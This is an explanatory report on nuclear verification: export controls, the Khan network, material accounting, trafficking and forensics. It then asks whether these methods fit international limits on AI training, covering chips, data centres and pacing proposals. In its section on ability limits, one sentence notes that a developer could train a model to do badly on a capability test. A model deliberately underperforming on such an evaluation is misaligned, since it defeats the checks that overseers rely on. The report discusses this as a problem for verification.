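A refusal to admit inspectors is also evidence of a secret plant, but its strength depends on how likely a state without one is to refuse. Suppose a state with a secret plant would refuse nine times in ten, and a state without one three times in ten. A refusal then triples the odds that there is a plant. But if an innocent state fears, as Iran says it does, that inspectors' findings will guide bombers, it may also refuse nine times in ten. In that case, a refusal doesn't change the odds.

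Even a finding of breach does not get inspectors access. The board referred North Korea to the Security Council in April 1993, and in May the council called on the country to reconsider leaving the treaty but imposed no penalty. The council first imposed sanctions over North Korea's nuclear programme in October 2006, days after the country's first nuclear test.

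## Tracing nuclear components and materials through trade

A state that keeps inspectors out of its enrichment plants usually still has to buy equipment abroad to build them. The wall of a centrifuge rotor moves faster than sound, and most materials would tear apart at that speed, so makers use high-strength aluminium, special steels or carbon fibre. A plant also needs vacuum pumps, valves that withstand corrosive uranium gas, and frequency converters, which supply the motors with high-frequency current. Relatively few companies make these goods to the required standard, and most are in countries that control exports.

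Centrifuge plants also need a large number of parts. Libya ordered a plant of 10,000 centrifuges, which would have needed about a million parts, according to *AQ Khan Redux?*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. At about 100 parts per centrifuge, even the roughly 1,070 centrifuges that could make one bomb's worth of uranium a year would need more than 100,000 parts.

Goods used in centrifuge plants also go into aircraft, textile mills and chip factories, so a single order for pumps is weak evidence of a weapons programme. Analysts look for goods that don't fit the buyer's business, and for separate orders that make sense together only in a centrifuge plant.

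### Lists, licences and refusals

Governments coordinate their export controls through the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). They founded it after India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The group has 48 participating governments, including the United States, Russia and China, but it is not based on a treaty, according to its *NSG FAQ*. Each government applies the group's guidelines through its own laws.

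The guidelines cover two lists. The first, the trigger list, contains items made specifically for nuclear use, such as reactors, fuel and complete centrifuges. Exporting one triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards in the receiving country. The second list covers dual-use goods, which have both civilian and weapons uses. Governments added it after inspectors found how much ordinary industrial equipment Iraq had imported for its secret programme. It had about 65 items when it took effect on 1 January 1993, according to VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*. The list's categories include industrial equipment, materials, parts for separating isotopes and test instruments.

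A company that wants to export a listed item applies to its government for a licence and states who will use the item and why. Officials check whether the buyer exists, whether it plausibly needs the quantity ordered, and whether it has links to a weapons programme. They can demand a written promise not to resell the item. They sometimes visit the buyer, but a visit shows only where the item is that day, and the buyer can move it afterwards.

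When a government in the Nuclear Suppliers Group refuses a dual-use sale, it notifies the other members. They are not supposed to approve essentially the same sale without consulting that government first, so a buyer cannot simply try the next country. The group also tells suppliers to be especially cautious about sensitive exports to a state if more than one government has refused dual-use sales to organisations there.

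Many suspicious enquiries never reach a licensing office because the seller turns them down. Governments therefore ask firms to report customers who can't explain what a product is for, decline installation and training, or give a freight company's address as the final destination. One report may mean little, but if makers of five different components report the same trading company, officials can see a pattern that no single firm could.

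A buyer can also avoid the lists by ordering a product just below the listed specification. Catch-all rules are meant to close this gap. Since 2004, Nuclear Suppliers Group governments have agreed to require a licence for unlisted goods that "are or may be intended" for a nuclear explosive activity, according to the group's *Are there provisions to control items that are not listed*. The requirement usually applies when officials have warned the exporter, or when the exporter knows or suspects the purpose. Customs officers can then stop even an ordinary pump, but only if someone has learned enough about the buyer.

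### How the Khan network supplied Libya

In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European enrichment company. He saw centrifuge designs and learned which firms made the parts. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 and built up its enrichment programme with equipment from many of the same suppliers. A Dutch court convicted him in 1983 of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because prosecutors had not served the summons properly.

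By 1987 Khan's contacts were selling as well as buying. They supplied centrifuge drawings and parts to Iran, then centrifuge technology to North Korea, and from 1997 they worked on Libya's order for 10,000 centrifuges. Libya also received uranium hexafluoride and a weapon design. If each centrifuge did 5 units of separative work a year, the Libyan plant could have made about nine significant quantities of 90% enriched uranium annually. It is still unclear how much of this trade the Pakistani government approved.

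The Khan network divided the work between countries. American and British investigators identified about half a dozen key workshops, each chosen for the component it could make, according to Dawn's *Khan network supplied N-parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia*.

| Place | Part in the Libyan order |
|---|---|
| Pakistan | Centrifuge designs |
| Malaysia | Machined centrifuge parts |
| Switzerland | Machined parts, and an engineer who helped buy metal |
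| Turkey | Motors and electrical equipment |
| South Africa | Pipework to feed uranium gas through the centrifuges |
| Dubai | Trading company that received and forwarded the goods |

B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, arranged much of the trade. He was the controlling shareholder of the trading company there, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nonproliferation*. The Malaysian parts came from Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), which also made components for cars and the oil industry. It sent four consignments to Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003, according to OODA Loop's *Malaysian Company Tied to Nuclear Trade Network*.

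American spy satellites followed the last cargo to Dubai. There, the network relabelled it "used machinery" and put it on a German-owned ship, the BBC China, according to Frontline World. After the ship passed through the Suez Canal, Washington ordered its seizure. On 4 October 2003, Italian officials searched it in the port of Taranto and confiscated five containers. The parts were in wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo, according to the Malaysian police report published by Iran Watch. The officials missed another container, which held centrifuge parts from Turkey. It reached Libya and was discovered only in March 2004.

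The seizure made Libya's enrichment project much harder to deny, and Libya renounced nuclear weapons in December 2003. The seizure was not the only reason Libya gave up its programme, since it had already begun secret talks with Britain and the United States that March.

The CIA and MI6 took the case to Malaysian police on 10 November 2003, according to the *Malaysia Police Report into AQ Khan network* (2004). The seizure also led to a raid near Johannesburg, where South African officials found pipework for 1,000 centrifuges. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* reported that the plant could have made enough uranium for several bombs a year. That would have required several thousand centrifuges, since 1,000 would have made slightly less than one significant quantity a year from natural uranium. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. Pakistan's president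 pardoned him, and the government never let foreign investigators question him in person.

### What the controls missed

The network sold centrifuge technology for about 16 years, partly because it worked in Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, which includes Dubai. Neither country belonged to the NSG, and both had weak export laws. It also helped that no workshop needed to know the whole design. SCOPE admitted making the parts but said it did not know their final destination, according to Dawn.

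The network also bought semi-finished metal. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010) describes how the network organised the supply of hundreds of tonnes of aluminium, much of it in partly machined tubes and rods that workshops then cut to their final shape. A seller who checked the customer would have found a real engineering company with a plausible use for the metal.

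Intelligence agencies could connect these separate purchases. The CIA had tracked Khan since the late 1990s and apparently had a source inside the network, according to Time's *The Man Who Sold the Bomb*. But the agencies let the trade continue while they learned more. The cargo on the BBC China was the fourth shipment from the Malaysian factory, so the first three had presumably got through. One reason to wait was that arresting one supplier early might have warned the others, but Iran and North Korea kept what they had bought.

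In April 2004 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which requires every state to control nuclear exports and goods passing through its ports. With such laws, Malaysia and Dubai could have stopped the parts if someone had told them which shipments to inspect. Supplier controls also become less effective once a state can make its own equipment. Iran now builds its own centrifuges, so the main things left to monitor are imported materials and the components that are harder to make.

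### Iran's procurement channel

The 2015 nuclear deal gave Iran a single legal route for most sensitive nuclear imports. If a company wanted to sell Iran an item on either NSG list, except for some light-water reactor equipment, its government had to send a proposal to the Security Council. A working group of the deal's parties, including Iran, had up to 30 working days to review it. If the group recommended approval, the sale could go ahead unless the Council rejected it within five working days. Iran had to let the IAEA check how it used trigger-list items, and the exporting state could check how it used dual-use items.

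The channel was useful mainly because a listed item that turned up in Iran without an approval or an exemption was evidence of smuggling, and nobody had to prove what Iran wanted it for. But the channel handled only a few dozen proposals. Companies had less reason to use it after the United States left the deal in 2018 and threatened foreign firms that traded with Iran.

The channel closed in 2025. In August, Britain, France and Germany triggered the deal's "snapback" clause, which would restore the old UN sanctions after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. The negotiators had designed the clause so that no permanent member could veto the sanctions' return. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four votes, and the UN Secretariat treats them as in force again from 27 September. They include a ban on nuclear trade, according to FDD (2025),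 a think tank that favours pressure on Iran.

Russia and China maintain that snapback never took effect, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. In their view, the resolution that created the channel expired on 18 October 2025 and no UN sanctions replaced it. The channel has ended whether or not snapback took effect. Both countries are still in the NSG, so its guidelines apply to their exports to Iran even if they reject the sanctions.

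Snapback also revived a sanctions committee and authorised a panel of experts to report on violations. The UN secretary-general proposed members, but the panel never got the approval it needed. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). Eight days later the United States asked the Council to extend the panel's mandate for a year. Unlike the return of the sanctions under snapback, this extension could be vetoed. Eleven of the 15 members voted in favour, but Russia and China vetoed the resolution (Newsday, 2026, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*).

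The panel's mandate was due to end on 26 September. The United States said it would now try to get a chair appointed for the committee and update the list of sanctioned people and companies, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). France, Germany, Britain and the United States could also form their own monitoring team.

### North Korea after the UN panel

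Until 2024, a UN panel of experts reported twice a year on how North Korea was evading sanctions. It included Russian and Chinese experts, so its findings took a long time to negotiate but were hard to dismiss as Western accusations. Russia vetoed the panel's renewal in March 2024, and its mandate ended on 30 April.

That October, 11 countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). Its members are the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea. It has published three reports:

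| Date | Subject |
|---|---|
| 29 May 2025 | Military cooperation between North Korea and Russia |
| 22 October 2025 | Cyberattacks and information-technology work |
| 16 September 2026 | North Korean labourers abroad |

None of these reports is mainly about purchases for the nuclear programme. They are relevant because stolen cryptocurrency and workers' wages can pay for such purchases, but they are a poor substitute for tracing the components themselves. Tracing them is still needed. North Korea unveiled a new plant for nuclear material on 4 June 2026, and South Korean authorities judged that it enriches uranium, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

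The team works from its members' information and from open sources. Before publishing its third report, it warned 35 countries and gave them a chance to respond, according to MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026). Western governments may share more with such a team than they would with a panel that included Russians. But Security Council Report notes that some Council members seem to give the team less authority than a UN body. It suggests that the team admit more countries and explain more of how it works.

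In late October 2026, the 11 countries and the European Union issued a joint statement supporting continued enforcement of the sanctions. North Korea called it a "strategic failure", according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

### Matching exports with imports

Trade in uranium and plutonium is easier to follow than trade in pumps, because every legal shipment should appear in two countries' accounts. Under safeguards agreements, the exporting and importing states each report a transfer to the IAEA, normally within 30 days of the end of the month. The agency pairs the two reports and asks about any that don't match. Most mismatches have harmless causes, such as different batch names or a shipment that left in one month and arrived in the next.

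Small differences between shipped and received weights are usually measurement error, as they are in a plant's own accounts. But if ten containers left and nine arrived, the missing one has to be found. States that apply the Additional Protocol also report exports of trigger-list equipment every three months, and the IAEA can ask the importing state to confirm the exports.

Matching export reports against import reports fails when neither state reports the transfer, as happened in two cases. Iran imported about 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium from China in 1991 without telling the IAEA, which received confirmation only in 2003. Tahir told Malaysian police that Khan's network had flown uranium hexafluoride from Pakistan to Libya around 2001.

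Much of the world's uranium travels as uranium hexafluoride in steel cylinders. The standard cylinder for reactor-grade material holds about 2,277 kg, of which 67.6%, or about 1,540 kg, is uranium. At 5% enrichment, this includes 77 kg of uranium-235, so a full cylinder holds roughly one significant quantity of low-enriched uranium.

A larger type of cylinder carries natural uranium. It holds about 12.5 tonnes of hexafluoride, which contains 8.4 tonnes of uranium, less than the 10-tonne significant quantity for natural uranium. But producing a kilogram of 90% enriched uranium takes 218 kg of feed, so one cylinder could provide nearly 39 kg, or about 1.4 significant quantities of highly enriched uranium. A state with a secret enrichment plant might therefore need to hide only one such cylinder.

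Each cylinder has a metal plate with a serial number, which inspectors record when they measure and seal the cylinder. Tracking a cylinder from plant to plant is harder, because companies record the numbers in different ways and the plates become hard to read after years outdoors. The transport industry has drawn up a standard for a unique, machine-readable label that would let every plant identify a cylinder the same way. Someone still has to weigh and measure the cylinder, because a label cannot show what is inside.

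### What the trafficking database counts

The IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database collects reports of nuclear and other radioactive material that has gone missing or turned up where it should not be. By the end of 2025 it held 4,626 incidents since 1993, as Nuclear Engineering International reports:

| Group | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Likely connected with trafficking or malicious use | 359 | 8% |
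| Unclear intent | 1,120 | 24% |
| Unlikely to be connected with either | 3,147 | 68% |

The first group averages about 11 incidents a year. Only 14% of all incidents involved nuclear material such as uranium or plutonium. Many of the others involved radioactive sources from hospitals and industry, which thieves may want for their scrap value. Most seizures of material that could be used in a weapon involved a few grams, and the last one measured in kilograms was in 1994, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026).

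Radioactive material is most vulnerable to theft during transport. Of the 730 thefts and attempted thefts in the IAEA's database, almost 55% took place during authorised transport, and in the past decade that share has risen to nearly 70%. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) puts shipments of radioactive material at about 20 million a year, so known thefts are very rare by comparison. But in most of the transport thefts, the material has not been recovered.

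These figures are a poor measure of how much trafficking takes place. States report voluntarily, and only 34 of the 145 participants reported anything in 2025. They submitted 236 reports, up from 147 the year before, but the IAEA attributes the increase to late reports of older incidents. Successful sales are also the incidents least likely to reach the database. About 2 kg of 90% enriched uranium went missing from an institute in Abkhazia, a breakaway region of Georgia, during the conflicts of the 1990s. Georgia had still not reported the loss to the IAEA by 2007, as *Uranium Smuggling Case* (Sokova, Potter and Chuen, 2007) pointed out.

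### From a plastic bag in Tbilisi to a probable origin

When police seize nuclear material, scientists use nuclear forensics to try to work out who made it and where it escaped control. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2007) describes nuclear forensics as analysing a material's chemistry, its isotopes and the shape of its particles. A 2006 seizure in Georgia shows how much this analysis can reveal.

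A Georgian agent posing as a buyer for a "very serious organization" first obtained a 2.5-gram sample. On 1 February 2006 the police arrested Oleg Khintsagov, a small-time Russian smuggler, and three Georgians in Tbilisi. Khintsagov had greenish-grey powder in plastic bags and wanted $1 million for it. Press accounts give its weight as about 100 grams, but Georgia's report to the IAEA gives 79.5 grams. He said he could supply another 2 to 3 kg, which at the same enrichment would have been about a tenth of a significant quantity.

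According to *100 Grams (and Counting…)* (Bronner, 2008), a relative who had worked for Russian customs helped him avoid the radiation detectors at the border. Highly enriched uranium is also hard to detect, because its radiation is weak and a little lead can absorb most of it. The investigation succeeded because of informants and an undercover agent.

Georgia gave samples to the United States and Russia. The Russian results appear in a confidential letter from the FSB, Russia's security service, which Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russia Remains in Denial Regarding Existence of Nuclear Bazaar* describes. Together, the two countries' findings narrowed down the source:

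| Finding | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| 89.451% uranium-235 (American laboratory), 89.38% (Russian experts) | Practically weapons-grade, and the two samples probably came from one batch |
| Uranium oxide powder | Material from a fuel or processing plant, not a finished bomb part |
| Traces of uranium-236 | At least some of the uranium had been in a reactor |
| Production about ten years earlier | A time when security at Russian plants was poor |
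| Composition clearly different from uranium seized in Georgia in 2003 | A separate batch, and possibly a separate theft |

Scientists can date uranium from its decay products, as they do plutonium. Purification removes thorium from uranium, and new thorium-230 then builds up as uranium-234 decays with a half-life of about 245,000 years. After ten years, there are roughly 28 thorium-230 atoms for every million uranium-234 atoms. Laboratories can measure such ratios in very small samples. The result shows when the uranium was last purified, but not when it was stolen.

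The uranium-236 narrows the search because few countries have recovered uranium from used fuel and also made highly enriched uranium from it. Russia is one of them. The deputy director of a Russian institute publicly called the sample "regenerated" uranium, meaning uranium recovered from used fuel. He said the sample was too small to identify the source and that Georgia had ignored a request for more. But in its letter, the FSB made no such request or complaint, and said the Russian nuclear industry could have produced the material. A full analysis takes only a few grams, according to the Arms Control Association's *HEU Smuggling Sting Raises Security Concerns* (2007).

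The most likely source is therefore a Russian plant, but the case for a particular one is weaker. Both Khintsagov and the man arrested in 2003 said their uranium came from Novosibirsk, where a large nuclear fuel factory had recorded thefts in the 1990s. But smugglers have reasons to lie about their suppliers, and the two batches differed. The difference doesn't rule out Novosibirsk, because a factory that processes uranium from several sources can produce both batches.

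Investigators could test the claim by comparing the powder with samples or production records from the factory, but Russia holds both. The IAEA had the same problem with the enriched particles in Iran until Pakistan handed over centrifuge parts for comparison. Nobody has publicly confirmed which plant the Georgian powder came from, or found the other 2 to 3 kg that Khintsagov offered.

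## Does the nuclear comparison hold for AI training?

Researchers who want international limits on AI often look to nuclear verification for methods. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field, many of which discuss the IAEA as a model. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) was the first detailed comparison of verification in the two fields. Baker did most of the work as a contractor for OpenAI.

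The argument for using nuclear methods on AI training has five premises:

1. Advanced AI needs a large amount of a scarce physical input, AI chips.
2. Only a few companies make that input.
3. Using it on a large scale leaves visible signs.
4. Inspectors can tell permitted uses from banned ones without learning secrets.
5. They can find a violation in time for governments to respond.

If each of the five premises had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only 33%. But the premises are not independent. A good record of where chips went could make up for a lack of visible signs, while more efficient training would weaken several premises at once.

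### Chips as the counterpart of uranium

A nuclear bomb requires kilograms of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and there is a limit to how much better engineering can reduce that amount. Baker reports that critics of the IAEA's "significant quantities" think a bomb might take only between one-half and one-eighth of those amounts.

AI training has no known floor of this kind. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute. Suppose, for illustration, that they halve the compute needed every year. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would then take about 3 × 10^24 in five years. With chips that can perform 10^15 operations a second and run at 40% of that rate for 90 days, a developer would need about 1,000 chips instead of about 32,000. A treaty that fixed its limit at 10^26 FLOP would no longer stop anyone from training that model.

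Baker proposes lowering the threshold as training becomes more efficient. This works for a while, but verifiers then have to monitor more and smaller users. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) limits its proposals to work that uses thousands of chips for several months, so as not to intrude on smaller projects. After five years, the model in the example would be at the bottom edge of that range. A compute limit can therefore delay the spread of a given ability but not prevent it indefinitely.

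Copying is a harder problem. A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that anyone with access to the weights can copy and distribute them without the physical constraints that apply to fissile material. Accountants may notice a theft of plutonium because some of the stock is missing, but copying weights leaves the original in place, so there is no shortfall to find.

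Anyone with a copy of a model's weights still needs chips to run it for many users, and a treaty could require developers to guard their weights. Neither helps much once a company has published a dangerous model for anyone to download. Hatz notes that this risk has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls that rely on hardware.

A developer can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation, to get some of the stronger model's ability with much less compute. But the stronger model has to exist first, so a limit that delays the leading developers also delays those who distill their models.

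### Few makers, and few signs of use

The second premise holds better for chips than for nuclear goods. According to Baker, the supply of high-end chips is highly concentrated, while uranium sources and nuclear plants are relatively spread out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* objects that border guards can detect nuclear material by its radiation but have no similar way to find smuggled chips. The difference is smaller than this suggests, because highly enriched uranium is also hard to detect, as the Georgian smuggling case showed.

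More importantly, a state cut off from foreign chips may build its own factories, as Iran did for centrifuges. An agreement could cover those factories too. American and Soviet inspectors once lived beside missile assembly plants in each other's countries, three in total, and checked anything leaving that was large enough to hold a banned missile. The United States and Russia left this practice out of New START, their 2010 treaty on long-range weapons, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful. It would also be harder at a chip factory, because chips are small enough to carry out in a pocket.

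The comparison is weaker for physical signs. Fission leaves xenon in the air and particles on surfaces, but computation leaves no such residue, and Baker found no obvious AI counterpart to environmental sampling. A large data centre does need buildings, cooling and a lot of electricity, and an oversized power supply helped inspectors recognise Iraq's calutron plant. These signs can show that someone is running many chips, but not what the chips are computing.

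A developer could also split the work among 32 data centres with 1,000 chips each instead of using one with 32,000, and each might pass for an ordinary commercial centre. Baker and colleagues therefore want verifiers to rule out large, decentralised collections of chips as well as hidden data centres. Splitting the work does not reduce the number of chips, so a verifier who had tracked them from the factory could still notice that 32,000 were missing. Chips that train one model together also have to exchange results, and slow links between sites can leave them idle.

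Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty with centrifuge plants, and Baker concludes that the IAEA needs tips from intelligence agencies to find secret ones. A verifier of AI limits would probably need such tips too.

### Telling uses apart, and in time

The IAEA's pipe monitors measure enrichment without revealing how a plant's centrifuges work. Under New START, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their design. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, and inspectors told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

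AI chips are harder to check because the same chips can be used to train a banned model one day and to answer customers' questions the next. The code, data and weights would show the difference, but those are what companies and armed forces most want to keep secret. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks, from security features in the chips to interviews with staff, and think each could eventually provide meaningful evidence on its own. But they add that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested, so the fourth premise is still a research goal.

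The fifth premise depends on how long a violation takes. The IAEA aims to detect the removal of separated plutonium within a month. With 32,000 chips, the training run in the example would take 90 days, so inspectors who came monthly would find it with about two months to go. With 130,000 chips, the run would take about 22 days and could be over before inspectors arrived. They could then seize the chips, but the developer might already have hidden copies of the model.

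Governments may also respond slowly. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that any institution for governing AI would have to allow for the technology developing faster than diplomacy. The dispute over inspections in Iran, unresolved after almost 18 months, shows how long a response can take. Instruments that report continuously would shorten the delay in detecting a violation. States could respond faster if they agreed in advance on the consequences, although they would still have to enforce them.

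### What the nuclear record supports

Baker examined how often the verification systems for three types of treaty had missed a serious violation. The strongest widely used system for each type had "zero known major failures".

| Type of treaty | Strongest system | Known serious cases |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on acquiring nuclear weapons | IAEA safeguards with the Additional Protocol | The IAEA found traces of undeclared nuclear activities in Iran |
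| American and Soviet or Russian arms limits | Satellites, data exchange and on-site inspections under the INF Treaty, START I and New START | The United States accused Russia of secretly developing and testing a banned missile |
| Test bans | The International Monitoring System | The network detected all six North Korean tests |

This is encouraging, but there were very few attempted violations to detect. A system that catches three out of three violations could still have a true miss rate as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. Baker also acknowledges that the public would not know about a violation that stayed secret. Weaker safeguards, without the Additional Protocol, missed secret nuclear work in Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran.

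Events since 2023 have added some doubts. If the American accusation about Lop Nur is right, the monitoring network recorded a nuclear test in 2020 but could not identify it as one. New START expired in February 2026, and Iran has kept inspectors away from its most important material. These last two cases show that a good system is useful only while states keep it in place, though they are not evidence against the detection methods.

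Baker's conclusion is qualified optimism about treaties on AI training that uses very large numbers of specialised chips. With two preparations, most of the foreseeable obstacles would be no worse than those that states overcame in nuclear arms control:

- Engineers would have to develop ways of checking chips that protect secrets, resist tampering and cost an acceptable amount.
- States would have to set up a limited verification system early, with powers they could extend when the political will arose.

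The second recommendation has good historical support, because the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. IAEA safeguards first covered only research and experimental reactors. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones.

The two countries also set a precedent for sharing secret information when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting AI data centres would cost about as much as inspecting nuclear plants, or less. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022. Baker's estimate leaves out the cost of adding verification features to the chips and any computing speed lost by using them.

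Feasible checks would not be enough to produce a treaty. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Hatz reports the view that the NPT became possible only when both superpowers saw that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons was in their own interest. Governments do not yet agree as much about the dangers of AI, and private companies are developing it.

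Hatz argues, in reply to critics, that the nuclear comparison can be useful even where the two fields differ, because it provides concepts for describing rivalry between states, warnings from failed policies, and precedents for ambitious proposals. These are good reasons to study nuclear history, but anyone who wants to reuse a nuclear method still has to show that it works on AI.

### Limits on compute and limits on ability

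A rule can limit how many operations a developer uses to train a model (a compute limit) or what the model can do (an ability limit), for example by setting a maximum score on a test of hacking skill. Baker and colleagues consider how to verify both kinds of rule, but warn that someone still has to show that following a rule reduces the danger.

Compute is much easier to measure. If verifiers know how many chips ran, how fast and for how long, they can estimate the total, even before training ends. But the total is only a rough guide to risk. A model trained below a compute limit may be dangerous, especially as methods improve, and one trained above it may be harmless.

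A model's abilities are closer than its training compute to what governments worry about, but nobody can measure them until the model is at least partly trained, and the result depends on the test. A developer could train the model to do badly on the test, or give it better software tools afterwards. The results would leave far more to argue about than the yields of Soviet nuclear tests, where the dispute centred on a single geological constant.

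Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, make a related objection. Nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently against objective standards. They argue that there is no comparable way to detect a harmful outcome from AI before it happens. Researchers are studying what happens inside models, but their methods do not yet provide evidence that all experts would accept.

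This objection is strong against limits on ability but much weaker against limits on compute, which is a physical quantity. Baker had already conceded that nuclear arms control has no obvious counterpart to checking software. Yet one of Baker's sample rules would require developers to stop training a model once its hacking ability reached a set level on "some objective benchmark", which needs the kind of standard that Fujimoto and Benz find lacking.

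### What current proposals would ask a verifier to check

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a joint statement by employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing the automation of AI research. It was published on 28 July 2026. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signatories, and the statement later listed 1,171. They fear that AI systems that automate AI research will improve faster than people can understand or control them. The statement sets no limit on compute or ability, so it contains no rule to verify yet, but the signatories want the means of verification to exist before anyone needs them.

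Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic and signed the statement, went further that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading company with access like an employee's, as some bank supervisors do, and called this the key step for making commitments verifiable. Democratic countries would then coordinate limits on the pace of AI, and finally seek agreement with authoritarian governments.

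*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law for the leading companies. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast companies could use AI to improve AI. Amodei still opposes a general pause. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) summarises the terms. Government or licensed testers could block a model's release or its training. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. It could not train or deploy models beyond certain levels of ability without matching gains in safety and security.

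Other proposals combine several kinds of limit. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that an agreement might cap computer code at 5% of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a threshold on tests of AI research. A blueprint from a leading developer, described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), would have an American government centre evaluate the most advanced models and measure how far AI was improving itself. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for published test results, regular risk reports and independent evaluators.

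These rules would require very different checks:

| Possible rule | What it limits | What a verifier would have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Training stays below a set number of FLOP | Compute | How many chips ran, how fast and for how long |
| Code makes up at most 5% of the training data | Data | What the developer really trained the model on |
| The model scores below a set level | Ability | That the test is sound and the developer submitted the right model |
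| A company waits 60 to 90 days | Use | When training ended, and what staff then used the model for |

Amodei's plan, as Parekh summarises it, sets no cap on compute. Chip counts would still help show that a company had no secret data centre where it could ignore the rules. But they would not show whether the company was keeping to the waiting period, because permitted and banned work could involve the same model on the same chips.

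Anthropic has adopted a shorter version for itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable, although safety and security research may continue. An evaluator would have to judge the purpose of each project, and some findings could improve both safety and cap
abilities. Amodei said the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026).

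Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days far too short. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate today's AI from a dangerous level. The 14-day waits would then add only 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 days under the proposed law.

Embedded evaluators could check such a wait at a cooperating company by reading its records and questioning its staff. Checking it between rival states would be much harder. A foreign government would have to accept inspectors in its most advanced laboratories, and a 14-day wait could begin and end between two monthly inspections.

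## Counting AI chips and finding data centres

A verifier looking for secret AI training can follow the chips from the factory or search for the buildings that house them. The chips are easiest to follow early in the supply chain, where a handful of companies do almost all the work, and larger buildings are easier to find.

### From lithography machine to server

An AI chip starts as part of a silicon wafer. A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer with light, one layer at a time. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that use it. A fabrication plant turns the patterned wafers into chips. Another plant packages each processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the processor working. A server maker then installs the packaged chips in a rack.

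| Stage | Main suppliers | What a verifier could count |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML | Machines, a few dozen a year |
| Fabrication | TSMC in Taiwan for most leading designs, SMIC in China for Huawei | Wafers |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States | Memory stacks |
| Packaging | Mainly TSMC | Finished processors |
| Servers | Dozens of companies in many countries | Servers and racks |

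The lithography machines are the easiest to count, but they also make phone chips and run for many years, so their number is a poor guide to how many AI chips exist. Packaging is a better place to count, because few plants do it and their output can be checked against the memory they receive. Each Nvidia B300 chip uses eight stacks of memory, so a plant that received 8 million stacks for B300s should have produced about a million chips, minus any it spoiled. Counting is harder after packaging because the chips pass through many assemblers, resellers and cloud companies.

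Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, an AI research group. Together they had the computing power of 2 million H100s, the 2022 Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit. Feith, in a piece published by the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites an estimate that American production in 2026 will equal about 6.89 million B300s, compared with 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei.

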